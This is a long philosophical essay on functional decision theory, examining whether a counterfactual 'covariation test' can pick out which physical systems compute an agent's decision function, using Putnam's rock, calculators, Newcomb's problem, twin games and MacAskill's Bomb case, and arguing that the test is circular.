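The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that every system performs every computation from the weaker claim that every system performs at least one. The repairs target the stronger claim and do not rule out the weaker one.

In *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, Campbell and Yang apply the counterfactual account to the planets. If the planets were moved to different positions, the laws of motion would reliably take them to different later positions. So the solar system computes the function from earlier positions to later ones, and every other deterministic system computes something in the same way. Critics treat this as a reason to reject the account. Campbell and Yang accept the result. They agree that the account would be a bad analysis of the everyday word "computer", but they think the result does no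 harm to the technical notion that the computational theory of mind relies on.

Other philosophers have tried to exclude more systems. Jack Copeland (1996) requires an architecture, an algorithm and what he calls an honest model, meaning that the labelling of the system's states has to be available before it runs and has to work for other inputs as well. Campbell and Yang argue that every deterministic system still meets these requirements. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, require that a physical state reveal exactly as much about the course of the computation as its label does. The traffic-light rock fails because knowing that its exact condition is in *s*4 reveals that it is on its second "red", which the label "red" doesn't reveal. Other proposals require the states to represent something, or the system to have computing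 as its function.

A functional agent doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it can allow that a rock computes something as long as the rock doesn't compute *f*. That concession would matter only if *f* were simple enough for many natural systems to compute it. A decision function that handles Newcomb's problem is complicated, and by Chalmers's standard very few physical systems would have the structure to compute it.

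### Changing the input and changing the sum

All of these repairs use physical counterfactuals, in which we imagine the system in another state or with another input and keep the mathematics the same. In the covariation test, we keep the input the same and imagine that the mathematics is different. When somebody has entered 6288 + 1048 on a calculator, the two kinds of counterfactual are easy to confuse, because a working calculator is supposed to display the correct sum under both.

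| | Keys pressed | Value of 6288 + 1048 | What we ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair | 6288 + 1049 | 7336, as it is | Would the display show 7337? |
| The covariation test | 6288 + 1048, as they were | 7337 | Would the display show 7337? |

Anyone with the calculator can answer the repair's question by pressing the keys. Pressing keys is no help with the covariation test's question.

Chalmers's answer to Putnam about vagueness doesn't work here either. A traffic light is green on many occasions, and we can require that amber follows on all of them. But 6288 + 1048 is never 7337, so if we required a process to change on every occasion when it is, the calculator, the rock and everything else would trivially meet the requirement.

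Demski once argued that this difference is smaller than it looks. In his reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he suggested that physics is mathematics, so a counterfactual about a physical system is a counterfactual about mathematics, and causal decision theorists have the same problem. A commenter answered that a physical system described by equations has well-defined counterfactuals, because one can change its state at some moment and let the equations run. Demski agreed and said he no longer endorsed the argument.

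### Which facts should we hold fixed?

Suppose a calculator sits next to a rock. At 12:00 somebody enters 6288 + 1048 on the calculator, and at 12:01 it shows 7336. Following Putnam, we let the rock's condition at 12:00 stand for "6288 + 1048" and its condition at 12:01 stand for "7336". To apply the covariation test, we suppose the sum is 7337 and ask what would be different at 12:01. The answer depends on what else we hold fixed.

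If we held every physical fact fixed, the calculator would still show 7336, which under our supposition is the wrong answer, and the rock wouldn't change either. Neither would be an instance of addition, and by the same reasoning nothing would be an instance of anything. Even the agent's own brain would do the same thing if *f*(*x*) were different. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, *f*(*x*) would have no arrows leading out of it, so one-boxing and two-boxing would have the same expected value and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

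Alternatively, we could assume that physical facts change with the mathematics wherever some mapping connects them. The calculator then shows 7337, as we wanted. But the rock also has a mapping, so at 12:01 it would be in the condition we had labelled "7337". The test would therefore count the rock as an instance, along with every other rock and wall.

The rock's behaviour if the sum had been different would not even be well defined. We didn't use the label "7337" when we drew up the mapping, so we can attach it to any condition we haven't used yet. Depending on our choice, the rock would have been a little warmer or a little cooler if the sum had been different. Kosoy and Appel's formal theory has a related difficulty, a case in which every program counts as running.

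Holding fixed the laws of physics and everything up to 12:00 doesn't settle what else would change, because what follows from the laws is itself a matter of mathematics. If we work out the display from the state of the chip, one transistor at a time, we in effect also work out the sum. If the sum were 7337, some step would have to come out differently and, as with adding by columns, we have no basis for saying which. MacAskill thinks much more would change. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, the world he imagines when he supposes that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 has no atoms or electrons.

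So to exclude the rock and keep the calculator, we need a reason to think that the display would change if the sum were different, while the rock would stay as it is.

### Labels that already contain the answer

One difference is that we made up the rock's labels after the fact. We knew the sum was 7336 and wrote "7336" next to whatever condition the rock was in at 12:01. Copeland makes this objection to Putnam. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, whoever constructs such a mapping is doing the work that the computation is supposed to do. With the calculator, we can choose a rule for reading the display before anyone presses a key, and the same rule will work for the next sum.

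But the timing can't be what matters, because Chalmers's dial lets us write the rock's labels in advance. Let the dial at 1 stand for "6288 + 1048" and the dial at 2 for "6288 + 1049". After one tick of the clock, let the first setting stand for "7336" and the second for "7337". We can do this for as many sums as the dial has settings. The labels are also right for inputs that nobody uses, because if the dial had been at 2, the rock would have ended up in the condition labelled "7337", so on paper the rock adds.

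The labels are a problem because we had to do all the additions ourselves to write them. By contrast, we can explain how to read a calculator, including which bars make up a 7 and that the leftmost digit counts thousands, without knowing what 6288 + 1048 is.

This gives us a better version of the complaint, one that bears directly on the covariation test. If the sum were 7337, whoever labelled the rock would have written "7337" on the first label, and the rock itself could have stayed exactly the same. The calculator's labels wouldn't change, because nobody used the sum to write them, so its display would have to change for the calculator to still be right.

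Much depends on the words "if the calculator is still to be right". Someone who holds every physical fact fixed agrees that the labels stay the same, and says that the calculator would be wrong. We can reply that the calculator computes addition, and that if a function's value were different, anything that computes it would give the different value. But this reply works only if we already know that the calculator computes addition and the rock doesn't, so supposing a different sum adds nothing to the verdict. This raises the question of whether the test is circular, that is, whether it must always rely on such prior knowledge. The same question arises when two different sets of instances would each pass.

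### Does the sum explain the display?

A second difference is that the sum seems to explain what the calculator shows. "Because that's what 6288 and 1048 add up to" is a good answer to why the display reads 7336. An explanation of the rock's temperature at 12:01 would involve the sun and the air, and mentioning the sum would not help anyone understand it.

A transistor-by-transistor explanation can also fully account for the display without mentioning addition, but it covers only one calculator and one sum. The arithmetical explanation also covers the calculator's other answers, and those of Yudkowsky and Soares's alien calculator, whose circuits may be completely different. If we used only the transistors, we would have to treat the agreement between the two displays as a coincidence. This is a reason to let both displays change when we suppose the sum is different, and it doesn't apply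 to the rock.

Chalmers's suggestion of a uniform mechanism is close to the same idea. The calculator adds 8 and 8 in the same way whenever they come up, whereas Putnam's state *a* groups conditions that have nothing in common except the label we gave them. Chalmers also considers requiring a system's states to be causally relevant to what it does, which would exclude the idle recorder. But he doubts that this would work for a machine that always prints 0 after a complicated calculation, such as testing whether a number is prime. Whether the number is prime explains nothing about the printout, even though the machine worked it out, so we would have to look for the explanation in the machine's internal states.

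Requiring an explanation doesn't exclude all rocks either. Suppose that a rock absorbs 6288 joules of heat from the sun and 1048 from the ground, and loses none. It gains 7336 joules because that is the sum of the two amounts. If it had absorbed 1049 joules from the ground, it would have gained 7337. We can read the result with a thermometer and a conversion fixed beforehand, without doing the addition ourselves. This rock adds two quantities of heat about as well as the solar system computes the laws of motion, and I can't see a principled way to count the calculator but not the rock. This is tolerable for functional decision theory, because the rock is an instance of addition and not of anything resembling an agent's decision function.

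The greater difficulty is to define explanation without using the notion we are trying to explain. On one influential view, one thing explains another if the second would have been different had the first been different. If so, saying that the sum explains the display just means that the display would have been different if the sum had been, which is the claim we wanted a reason for. An account based on generality, such as the point about the alien calculator, avoids this problem. But generality comes in degrees, and we would need to know how much is enough.

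### The cost of getting it wrong

MacAskill expects any account based on mappings to find many physical processes running many different algorithms. In his example, the process behind some part of the US economy "just happened to be isomorphic" with the agent's algorithm. If the agent imagines its algorithm having a different output, it must also imagine a different economy. This would probably change how good the imagined world is, for reasons unrelated to the boxes.

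Invented numbers show how serious the problem could be. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem values a dollar of national income as much as a dollar of its own, and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the economy follows *f*(*x*) under a mapping that pairs one-boxing with an economy $1 billion smaller. This lowers the expected value of one-boxing by $1,000,000, from $990,000 to −$10,000. Two-boxing is worth $11,000, so the agent two-boxes. If the mapping were reversed, one-boxing would be worth $1,990,000.

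Letting opposite mappings cancel out would remove the economy from the calculation, but it would also remove the predictor's simulation. The simulation has opposite mappings too, including one on which a printout of "one-box" goes with an output of "two-box". Without the simulation, the agent has no reason to one-box.

Whether MacAskill's economy is a counterexample depends on what "isomorphic" means. If the match comes from labels like the ones on Putnam's rock, a theory should not treat the economy as following *f*(*x*), and one that does gives terrible advice. If the economy had the same structure as the agent's algorithm, with parts that would interact in the right way under other conditions, it would be like the alien calculator, which just happens to add. A functional decision theorist could then say that the agent ought to take the economy into account, strange as that sounds. A decision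 algorithm is very unlikely to turn up by accident in a country's markets, so an agent that could recognise rigged labels would rarely have to worry about such a case.

Demski agreed with MacAskill that the possibility was one of the main obstacles to a satisfying theory. He wrote that a successful account "should not have this property", but he didn't have such an account.

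## Does the test pick out instances, or only things that depend on the output?

Suppose we had solved the problem of logical counterfactuals and could look up how any process would behave if *f*(*x*) were different. The covariation test would then give a definite answer for every process, but it would count some processes as instances that we believe don't run *f*, and miss some that we believe do.

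### Effects of the decision

Take an agent who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. If *f*(*x*) were "two-box", the agent's arm would reach for both boxes, the predictor's written note would read "two-box", and box B would probably be empty, which would change the agent's bank balance the next day. The arm, the note, the money and the bank balance all pass the test, as the scribe does, but none of them runs *f*. The arm only responds to signals from the brain, and the others don't compute anything.

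We can't exclude the arm by requiring a closer match with *f*(*x*), because the arm matches *f*(*x*) more closely than the simulation does. The simulation is wrong 1% of the time, and the arm hardly ever takes the wrong box. Anything an instance affects will vary with *f*(*x*) because the instance does.

### Copies that make no difference

The test also excludes some things that do run *f*. Suppose the other player in the twins' game is an exact copy of the agent, but an operator has rigged its controls to send "cooperate" whatever it decides. If *f*(*x*) were different, the copy would reach a different conclusion but the controls would send the same message, so the copy fails the test. That result is useful to the agent, who gets $1,001,000 by defecting against this copy and $1,000,000 by cooperating, but the copy still runs *f*.

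A backup computer fails the test in a similar way. Suppose the predictor runs her simulation on two computers, and a switch passes on the second computer's answer only if the first one crashes. If the first one doesn't crash, the second still computes *f*(*x*) in full, but its answer wouldn't reach the predictor whatever *f*(*x*) were. (If the second stays off until the first one crashes, the test is right to exclude it.) Philosophers who define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened have the same trouble with backups, and call these cases preemption.

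The third kind of case is a committee of nine in which one member is a copy of the agent and six others will vote yes whatever happens. The committee's decision would be the same for any value of *f*(*x*), so it fails the test even though one of its members runs *f*.

The test does better when there are more copies. Suppose six of the nine members are copies who vote yes, while the other three always vote no. The motion passes by 6 to 3. If one copy had voted no, it would still have passed by 5 to 4, so no single copy affects the result. But if *f*(*x*) were "no", all six copies would vote no and the motion would fail unanimously. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this difference using the distinction between a type, such as the letter A, and its tokens, the particular As on a page. A causal agent intervenes on the token "my action is *a*", while a functional agent intervenes on the type. So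 the test doesn't miss a copy just because the other copies would have secured the same result without it. It misses copies only when something that doesn't vary with *f*(*x*), such as the rigged controls or six fixed votes, prevents a change in their output from changing the result.

### A twin with a different program

A twin might also produce the same outputs as the agent by running a different program. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives examples such as two methods of sorting a list (bubble sort and quicksort) and two chess engines that always choose the same move. Whether changing *f*(*x*) changes the twin depends on what we suppose is different. If the correct order of a list were different, both sorting programs would return a different list, but if bubble sort made one odd swap, quicksort would run as before. Functional decision theorists suppose, as in the first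 case, that the function itself has a different output, so the twin's choice changes too.

Equal outputs are not always enough to show that the twin's choice depends on the agent's. Suppose both cooperate in every situation they will ever face, the agent after deliberating and the twin because its whole program is the instruction "cooperate". Over those situations they compute the same function, like Chalmers's two machines that always print 0. If the agent treats the twin's choice as varying with its own, it cooperates and gets $1,000,000. But the twin would have cooperated anyway, so defecting would have paid $1,001,000. The opposite mistake costs far more. If the twin really does deliberate and the agent treats its choice as fixed, both defect, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

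The agent can't settle this by comparing outputs, because whether the outputs are equal depends on what it decides. If it defects, it doesn't compute the same function as the one-line program. The covariation test gives the right answer here, provided our assumed account of logical counterfactuals is sensible. If *f*(*x*) were "defect", the one-line program would still cooperate, but the deliberating twin would defect.

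This also helps with a puzzle in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Someone is psychologically identical to the agent until the twins' game begins, and then defects. It seems the agent should defect too. But if both defect, they run the same algorithm, so the agent should cooperate. If the agent cooperates, they run different algorithms, so it should defect. The argument never settles because it uses the two final choices to decide whether the algorithms are the same. If we ask instead whether the other player would have chosen differently had *f*(*x*) been different, the answer doesn't change as the agent deliberates. The agent should cooperate if he would have, and defect if he wouldn't. In the first case, an agent that follows the theory will see him defect only if one of them makes a mistake.

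### An inaccurate simulation

We used probabilities to allow for simulations that are inaccurate because they occasionally malfunction. A real predictor would more likely run a simpler program than the agent's, and run it without errors. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* argues that in that case there is no fact about whether the predictor's program would output "two-box" if the agent's did, and that functional decision theory therefore gives no advice unless the simulation is exact.

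We have assumed that there is a fact about whether something is an instance, but the answer may not be a plain yes or no. Consider a calculator that rounds to the nearest ten, and so shows 7340 for 6288 + 1048. If the sum were 7337, it would still show 7340, but if the sum were 7346, it would show 7350. Its answer is wrong but still depends on the sum. It passes the lenient version of the test and fails the stricter ones, and we can't determine from the calculator which version to use.

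The agent needs to know how much the forecast would change if its output were different, which can differ from how often the predictor is right. If 99% of people one-box, a predictor who guesses "one-box" for everybody is right 99% of the time, but a functional agent takes both boxes, as it does for the predictor who looks at eye colour. If the predictor instead runs a crude simulation of the agent that is right only 60% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, the agent should one-box even though this predictor is less accurate, because one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once that accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

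### Scots and English

MacAskill's predictor who goes by nationality is the harder case. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that most ways of predicting people are like hers. A predictor might know how the agent has acted before, or might paint the transparent box green because she knows green is the agent's favourite colour. A predictor needs only to do better than chance. None of these predictors runs the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading of functional decision theory, an agent who follows it takes both boxes in most Newcomb problems. MacAskill thinks this defeats the theory's purpose, since the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to motivate it.

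Several people who commented on his post answered that two-boxing is correct in this case. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for no English person, an Englishman gets $1,000 by two-boxing and nothing by one-boxing. One commenter added that an evidential agent might two-box as well, because English one-boxers never find any money, so one-boxing is not evidence of a full box. This seems right, and it weakens MacAskill's complaint. If the agent knows its own nationality and the predictor's method, none of the three theories recommends one-boxing.

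When Demski suggested accepting the two-boxing verdict, MacAskill replied that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation. That is true of the usual story, but the story doesn't specify her method, so the agent has to allow for several. Let *h* be the probability that she runs a 99% accurate simulation, and suppose she otherwise goes by nationality. Switching from "two-box" to "one-box" raises the probability that box B is full by 0.98 × *h*. One-boxing is better when this is more than 0.001, so a 1 in 900 chance of a simulation is enough. A functional agent would two-box for the nationality predictor only if it were nearly certain of her method.

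Another commenter, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, divided predictors into those who use features the agent can control by deciding, and those who use features it can't, such as being Scottish. Demski similarly distinguished evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is only evidence about what is in the box, from functional ones, in which the forecast depends on the agent's function. He expected Yudkowsky and Soares to want two-boxing in some of the evidential ones. He conceded that functional decision theory two-boxes more often than we would like, and he treated MacAskill's examples as requirements for a good account of logical counterfactuals.

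Statistics about nationality can depend on *f*(*x*) to different degrees. In Demski's example, 10% of Scots would switch along with the agent, too few to overturn a 65% majority of two-boxers. If 20% would switch, the share of two-boxers would fall to 45% and the forecast would change. One of MacAskill's commenters noted that one-boxing might be right if Scotland were known for following functional decision theory. *Pragmatic FDT* instead advises such Scots to take both boxes, because the predictor responds to who they are and not to what they choose. They would then get the best outcome, a full box and the extra $1,000. This works for a single Scot who reasons differently from the Scots in the predictor's records, but if those Scots had faced the same choice and reasoned the same way, the records would have been different.

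The predictor who relies on the agent's past choices is similar. If we suppose that *f* is different in the earlier situations as well as in *x*, her records change and her forecast passes the test. But if the agent remembers what it did in those situations, we would be supposing something it knows to be false.

### Sudden jumps in the advice

MacAskill's objection about discontinuity also has a version without gradual change. In it, a physical process makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to be in their box. A functional agent takes both boxes, since this is a mere statistical regularity. In a variant, another person inspects the process and puts the money in the box whenever she sees that the process will lead to one-boxing. MacAskill presumes that a functional agent would now one-box, and asks why it should matter that the influence passes through another agent. He also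 asks how much she would have to understand about what she is doing.

The covariation test doesn't support his presumption. The process influences the agent's choice and not the other way round, so if *f*(*x*) were different, the process would stay the same, and so would the forecast of somebody who merely reads it off. The agent should therefore take both boxes in either version. The commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* made the same point, saying that the agent would one-box only if it thought the process was "logically downstream of its decision". If the person instead worked out what the agent's procedure would do under the influence of the process, she would be simulating the agent, and her forecast would depend on *f*(*x*). What matters is what she works out, so a thoughtless machine that worked out the same thing would do just as well.

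Some jumps remain, like the traveller's switch between hotels, and Demski answered that causal decision theory has them too. A causal agent may not know which of two causal structures a coin has selected. If we gradually change the coin's bias, the agent's best choice will switch at some point.

*Pragmatic FDT* accepts several jumps, in different directions. Its functional agent two-boxes against the nationality predictor, and usually two-boxes when the predictor is a shrewd person with a good but limited gut feeling. It one-boxes when the predictor is a full simulator. If the agent can tell whether it is inside the simulation, it one-boxes there, two-boxes in reality, and collects $1,001,000.

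This last agent is another counterexample to the test. Its situation in the simulation, *x*′, differs from its real situation, *x*. If we suppose only that *f*(*x*) is different, *f*(*x*′) stays the same and so does the simulation, although the predictor's computer runs *f* from start to finish. We could extend the supposition to the twin in the blue room because the function ignored the colour of the walls, but this function takes the difference between *x* and *x*′ into account.

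### Repairing the test

We could try counting only the things that depend directly on *f*(*x*). In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from *f*(*x*) to the act and the prediction, and box B is one step further down. So the money no longer counts, but the movement of the arm does, because it is the act. If we add nodes for the agent's brain and for the simulation, the arm and the note no longer count either. But a simulation runs in steps, each depending on the one before, so if we draw a node for every step, even its final answer no longer depends directly on *f*(*x*). What counts as direct therefore depends on how many nodes we draw. This restriction also wrongly counts a predictor who never runs *f* but proves on paper that the agent will one-box, and it doesn't help with the rigged copy or the backup.

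A stricter test could require a thing to change in a different way for each output. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because the money matches the two outputs as well as the simulation does. With three options, a box that is either full or empty fails, but so does a crude simulation that merges two of the options. The arm passes however many options there are, and the rigged copy never passes.

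We could also test for changes in internal states. If a change anywhere inside a process is enough, the rigged copy, the backup and the committee all pass, but so does the building that houses the predictor's computer. A stricter rule would require the inner steps to change in the way the agent's own steps would, and would count only the smallest process containing those steps. This excludes the building, the money, the note and the arm, but also the twin with a different program and the crude simulation, both of which the agent needs to take into account.

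| | Runs the agent's algorithm? | Output changes with *f*(*x*)? | Output depends on *f*(*x*) directly? | Inner steps change as the agent's would? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in box B | No | Yes | No | No |
| Predictor's note | No | Yes | No | No |
| Agent's arm | No | Yes | No | No |
| Copy with rigged controls | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Backup running in parallel | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deliberating twin, different program | No | Yes | Yes | No |
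| Crude simulation | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The fourth column is based on a graph with nodes for the brain and the simulation, but not for their separate steps. The last column matches the first in every row, as expected, because having the same inner steps is close to what running the same algorithm means.

### Choosing without instances

The agent doesn't need the last column to choose well. It has to consider the twin and the crude simulation even though they don't run its algorithm, and it can treat the rigged copy's move as fixed even though that copy does run it. One reply to all these counterexamples is therefore that the test doesn't identify instances well, and that a functional agent doesn't need a test that does.

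Yudkowsky and Soares's own calculation supports this. The agent sets *f*(*x*) to each option in turn and adds up the values of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The number of instances doesn't appear in the sum. In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 for box B, and it doesn't matter whether the predictor ran one simulation or took the majority verdict of a thousand, as long as those probabilities stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares even write that the predictor is "not literally implementing the same decision function" as the agent, but has an accurate mental representation of it. The money and the arm also belong in the sum, so it isn't a flaw that they pass the test.

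The reply works for the calculation, but someone has to draw the graph first. If the only reason to draw an arrow from *f*(*x*) to the predictor's computer is that the computer runs *f*, then drawing the graph already requires identifying instances. Instances may also matter to how the agent values outcomes. An agent that cares whether its copies suffer has to distinguish them from other things that depend on its decision, such as notes, which can't suffer.

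### Which of them am I?

MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. Demski replied that he was happy for functional decision theory to need such a fact, because he already needs it to say whether an organism is suffering and to deal with anthropic uncertainty, an agent's uncertainty about which of several observers it is. He thinks the physical facts bear on suffering only insofar as they determine which computation is running.

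MacAskill's Bomb case raises the question of self-location. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note in which she wrote that she had predicted Right. A functional agent takes Left because, if *f*(*x*) were "Left", the simulation would also have gone Left and there would almost certainly have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks taking Left is absurd, since the agent can see the bomb.

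One commenter pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw a bomb too, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. For an agent who would take Left, the real boxes contain a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake, so another commenter concluded that she is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left. The first commenter described a selfish agent who would take Right instead, because Left will kill her if she is the real person, and if she is the simulation, she will stop existing once she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her.

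Whichever of them is correct, both need a list of the places where the agent might be, and listing the things that depend on *f*(*x*) gives the wrong one. The bomb depends on *f*(*x*), but an agent who sees the bomb doesn't need to consider whether she is the bomb. The copy with rigged controls belongs on the list even though its output doesn't change with *f*(*x*), because it deliberates exactly as the agent does and could ask the same question.

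The method of prediction matters here, although it didn't for the expected value. If the predictor proved a theorem about the agent instead of simulating her, there may be no other instance that she could be. The covariation test doesn't distinguish between the proof and the simulation. One of MacAskill's commenters raised the possibility of accurate prediction without simulation, but also suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. The proof would then count as an instance, but this is a substantial claim about consciousness that the test doesn't support.

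Bentham's Bulldog rejects the whole line of thought because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows that she isn't the simulation. A commenter replied that this difference would then influence her decision, making the simulation a poor predictor of what she does. The reply holds for an agent who acts on the difference, like the one who one-boxes only when simulated, but not for an agent who notices that she is conscious and chooses as the simulation would anyway.

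Demski's argument also leaves open whether there is a fact about which computation a process runs. It shows only that someone who explains minds in terms of computation needs there to be one, as Demski acknowledges when he wonders what position MacAskill takes on consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology, as Searle did, doesn't need such a fact to hold that some organisms suffer. On that view, the agent in Bomb can be sure that she is not a program on the predictor's computer, and the number of processes running *f* makes no difference to where she might be.

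## Is the test circular?

The covariation test requires us to know how the simulation, the rock or the twin would behave if *f*(*x*) were different. In practice, functional decision theorists work this out by starting from the processes that compute *f*, letting those change and leaving the rest alone. But the test was supposed to identify those processes.

### The circle

Suppose an agent uses the covariation test to find out whether the predictor's computer runs her algorithm.

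1. The computer is an instance if it would behave differently were *f*(*x*) different, so she has to work out what would happen in that case.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares explain how to do this. She imagines a change in her function's output and in everything that subjunctively depends on it, and holds everything else fixed. So she has to know whether the computer subjunctively depends on *f*(*x*).
3. By their definition, it does if it computes *f*. So she has to know whether it computes *f*.

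Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue in a circle, because they explain dependence in terms of computation and never the reverse. The reasoning becomes circular when someone also uses the covariation test to explain what it takes to run an algorithm.

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) describes the problem of logical counterfactuals as working out which processes subjunctively depend on which, so that we can apply functional decision theory. On that description, anyone who had solved the problem would already know which processes vary with *f*(*x*), and wouldn't need the test. One approach in the post is to replace *f* with a similar function that actually has the other output. But we would have to make the replacement in every process that subjunctively depends on the agent's function, so we would already need to know which processes those are.

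### Three complaints

Someone who calls the test circular may mean that its definition explains nothing, that an agent could never use it to find her instances, or only that it defines two notions together.

The circularity objection holds against anyone who accepts both the covariation test and the method in step 2. The test defines "instance" in terms of what would change, and the method defines what would change in terms of "instance", so someone who understood neither would learn nothing from them. The objection no longer applies if someone can work out what would change without a list of instances.

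Circularity in the test wouldn't mean that an agent could never find her instances. A reader whose dictionary defines "hill" circularly can still learn to recognise hills by looking at some. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people have some ability to notice when somebody is predicting them, and to think about what their actions imply for the prediction. A functional agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change if her own algorithm had a different output, and these may be easier than reasoning about impossibilities in general.

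Defining two notions together is often harmless. The equations *x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = 3 − *x* each define one letter in terms of the other, but only *x* = 2 and *y* = 1 satisfy both. Any two equal numbers, however, satisfy the equations *x* = *y* and *y* = *x*. So we need to know how many lists of instances are consistent with the test.

### Every list passes

In a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the candidate instances of the agent are its brain, the predictor's simulation and a rock in the predictor's garden. Somebody has labelled the rock's conditions in advance, "one-box" if the rock is above 20°C at noon and "two-box" if it is cooler. The agent gets an extra $2,000,000 if the rock is in its "two-box" condition at noon. Only the weather affects the rock, and nothing the agent does now affects the simulation, which ran long ago.

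Let *S* be any list of candidates that includes the agent's brain. We can use *S* to define what would happen if *f*(*x*) had a particular value. Every candidate on the list does whatever corresponds to that value, and nothing else changes except as a result. For example, if the simulation is on the list, the contents of box B change with it.

Now we apply the test to each candidate. A candidate on the list does one thing if *f*(*x*) is "one-box" and another if it is "two-box", so it passes. A candidate not on the list does the same thing in both cases, because we haven't changed it and nothing on the list affects it, so it fails. The test therefore returns *S*, whichever list we started with. (The agent's arm and the money would also pass, as effects, but they are not among the three candidates.) The argument assumes only that each candidate has two distinguishable conditions to pair with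 the two outputs.

The choice of list matters a great deal to the agent. Let *p* be the probability that box B is full and *c* the probability that the rock is cool at noon, for lists that hold these facts fixed.

| Instances | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | *p* × $1,000,000 + *c* × $2,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + *c* × $2,000,000 + $1,000 | Two-box, by $1,000 |
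| Brain and simulation | $1,000,000 + *c* × $2,000,000 | $1,000 + *c* × $2,000,000 | One-box, by $999,000 |
| Brain, simulation and rock | $1,000,000 | $2,001,000 | Two-box, by $1,001,000 |

A list with the brain and the rock but not the simulation also passes the test, and it favours two-boxing. With ten candidates besides the brain, 1,024 different lists would pass. The rock and the calculator illustrate the two extremes. Holding every physical fact fixed is the same as using an empty list, and letting everything with a mapping change is the same as listing everything.

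Most functional decision theorists would choose the brain and the simulation. The weather will be the same whatever the agent does, so if she two-boxes because of the rock, she loses $999,000. But we know this because we know how simulations work and what heats a rock, and the test adds nothing to that knowledge.

Observation can rule out a list in one way, by showing that something on it doesn't match the algorithm's actual output. If warm is labelled "one-box", but *f*(*x*) is in fact "two-box" and the rock is warm at noon, then the rock can't be on the list under those labels. But with one decision and two conditions, the rock can easily match by luck, and someone who assigns the labels afterwards, as Putnam did, can make it match every time.

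### Keeping the predictor perfect

Listing only the brain also seems flawed, because it requires a perfect predictor to make a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection to causal decision theory. Their causal agent, Carl, walks away from a perfect predictor with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, he says he would have left with nothing, but that would mean the predictor had been wrong about him.

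We could therefore require that reliable matches stay in place when we suppose that *f*(*x*) is different. This rules out the brain-only list, but it also keeps matches that we should drop. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her. If she keeps this correlation in place, she expects to lose $900 by taking the $100, so she takes the $1, and the correlation continues. She should ignore the correlation and take the $100.

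Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that evidential agents keep too many correlations and causal agents too few. A correct rule would keep the match with the predictor and drop the match with the cosmic ray. Subjunctive dependence was meant to draw this distinction, so we can't assume the distinction when deciding what depends on *f*(*x*).

### Do causal theories have the same problem?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill calls functional decision theory a promissory note because nobody has explained what depends on what. Demski replied that Yudkowsky had answered this in his earlier work on timeless decision theory, a predecessor of functional decision theory. Causal decision theorists also assume a causal structure without explaining how we learn it, so the two theories are equally incomplete in this respect.

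Explaining causation in terms of interventions is also circular. Turning a grill's knob to see whether it affects the flame is a proper intervention only if we don't also change the flame in some other way, such as by bumping a second valve. Changing the flame means causing it to change, so we need the notion of causation to define an intervention.

This circularity is less serious, because the causal knowledge we need concerns different links from the one we are testing. We need to know that no elbow touched the second valve, but we can check that without knowing whether the knob works. If a causal graph wrongly omits the path from the knob to the flame, turning the knob will show the error. With the rock, we are trying to find out whether it would change, but we can't say without already knowing whether it is on the list, and nobody can set *f*(*x*) to another value to check.

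The comparison does show that a theory of choice can rely on another theory for its graph, as causal decision theorists can rely on Pearl's. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes functional decision theory as a version of causal decision theory that uses logical instead of physical causation, and says that for this "something like a formal theory of logical causality would be needed". *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* says more bluntly that taking as given the function that gives the probability of each outcome for each act "would be to ignore the problem at hand".

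### Do causal theorists suppose anything impossible?

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that causal agents reason about impossibilities, since they imagine their act changing while the output of their decision function stays the same. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that someone who considers one-boxing imagines a situation in which her decision function outputs "one-box", which is possible. He says that the causal theories of David Lewis, James Joyce and Brian Skyrms don't involve supposing anything impossible, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

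A causal theorist still has to choose which possible situation to consider. The agent's brain might have been different from birth, or some small event just before the choice might have turned out differently. But 6288 + 1048 is still 7336 in all of these situations, and choosing among them doesn't require a list of the systems that compute something.

Schwarz asks why a functional agent doesn't suppose something possible too, such as that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem. This supposition has the same limits as setting the agent's innards. It would avoid the circularity if the predictor had scanned her brain, but it doesn't help with a twin who merely happens to run the same algorithm.

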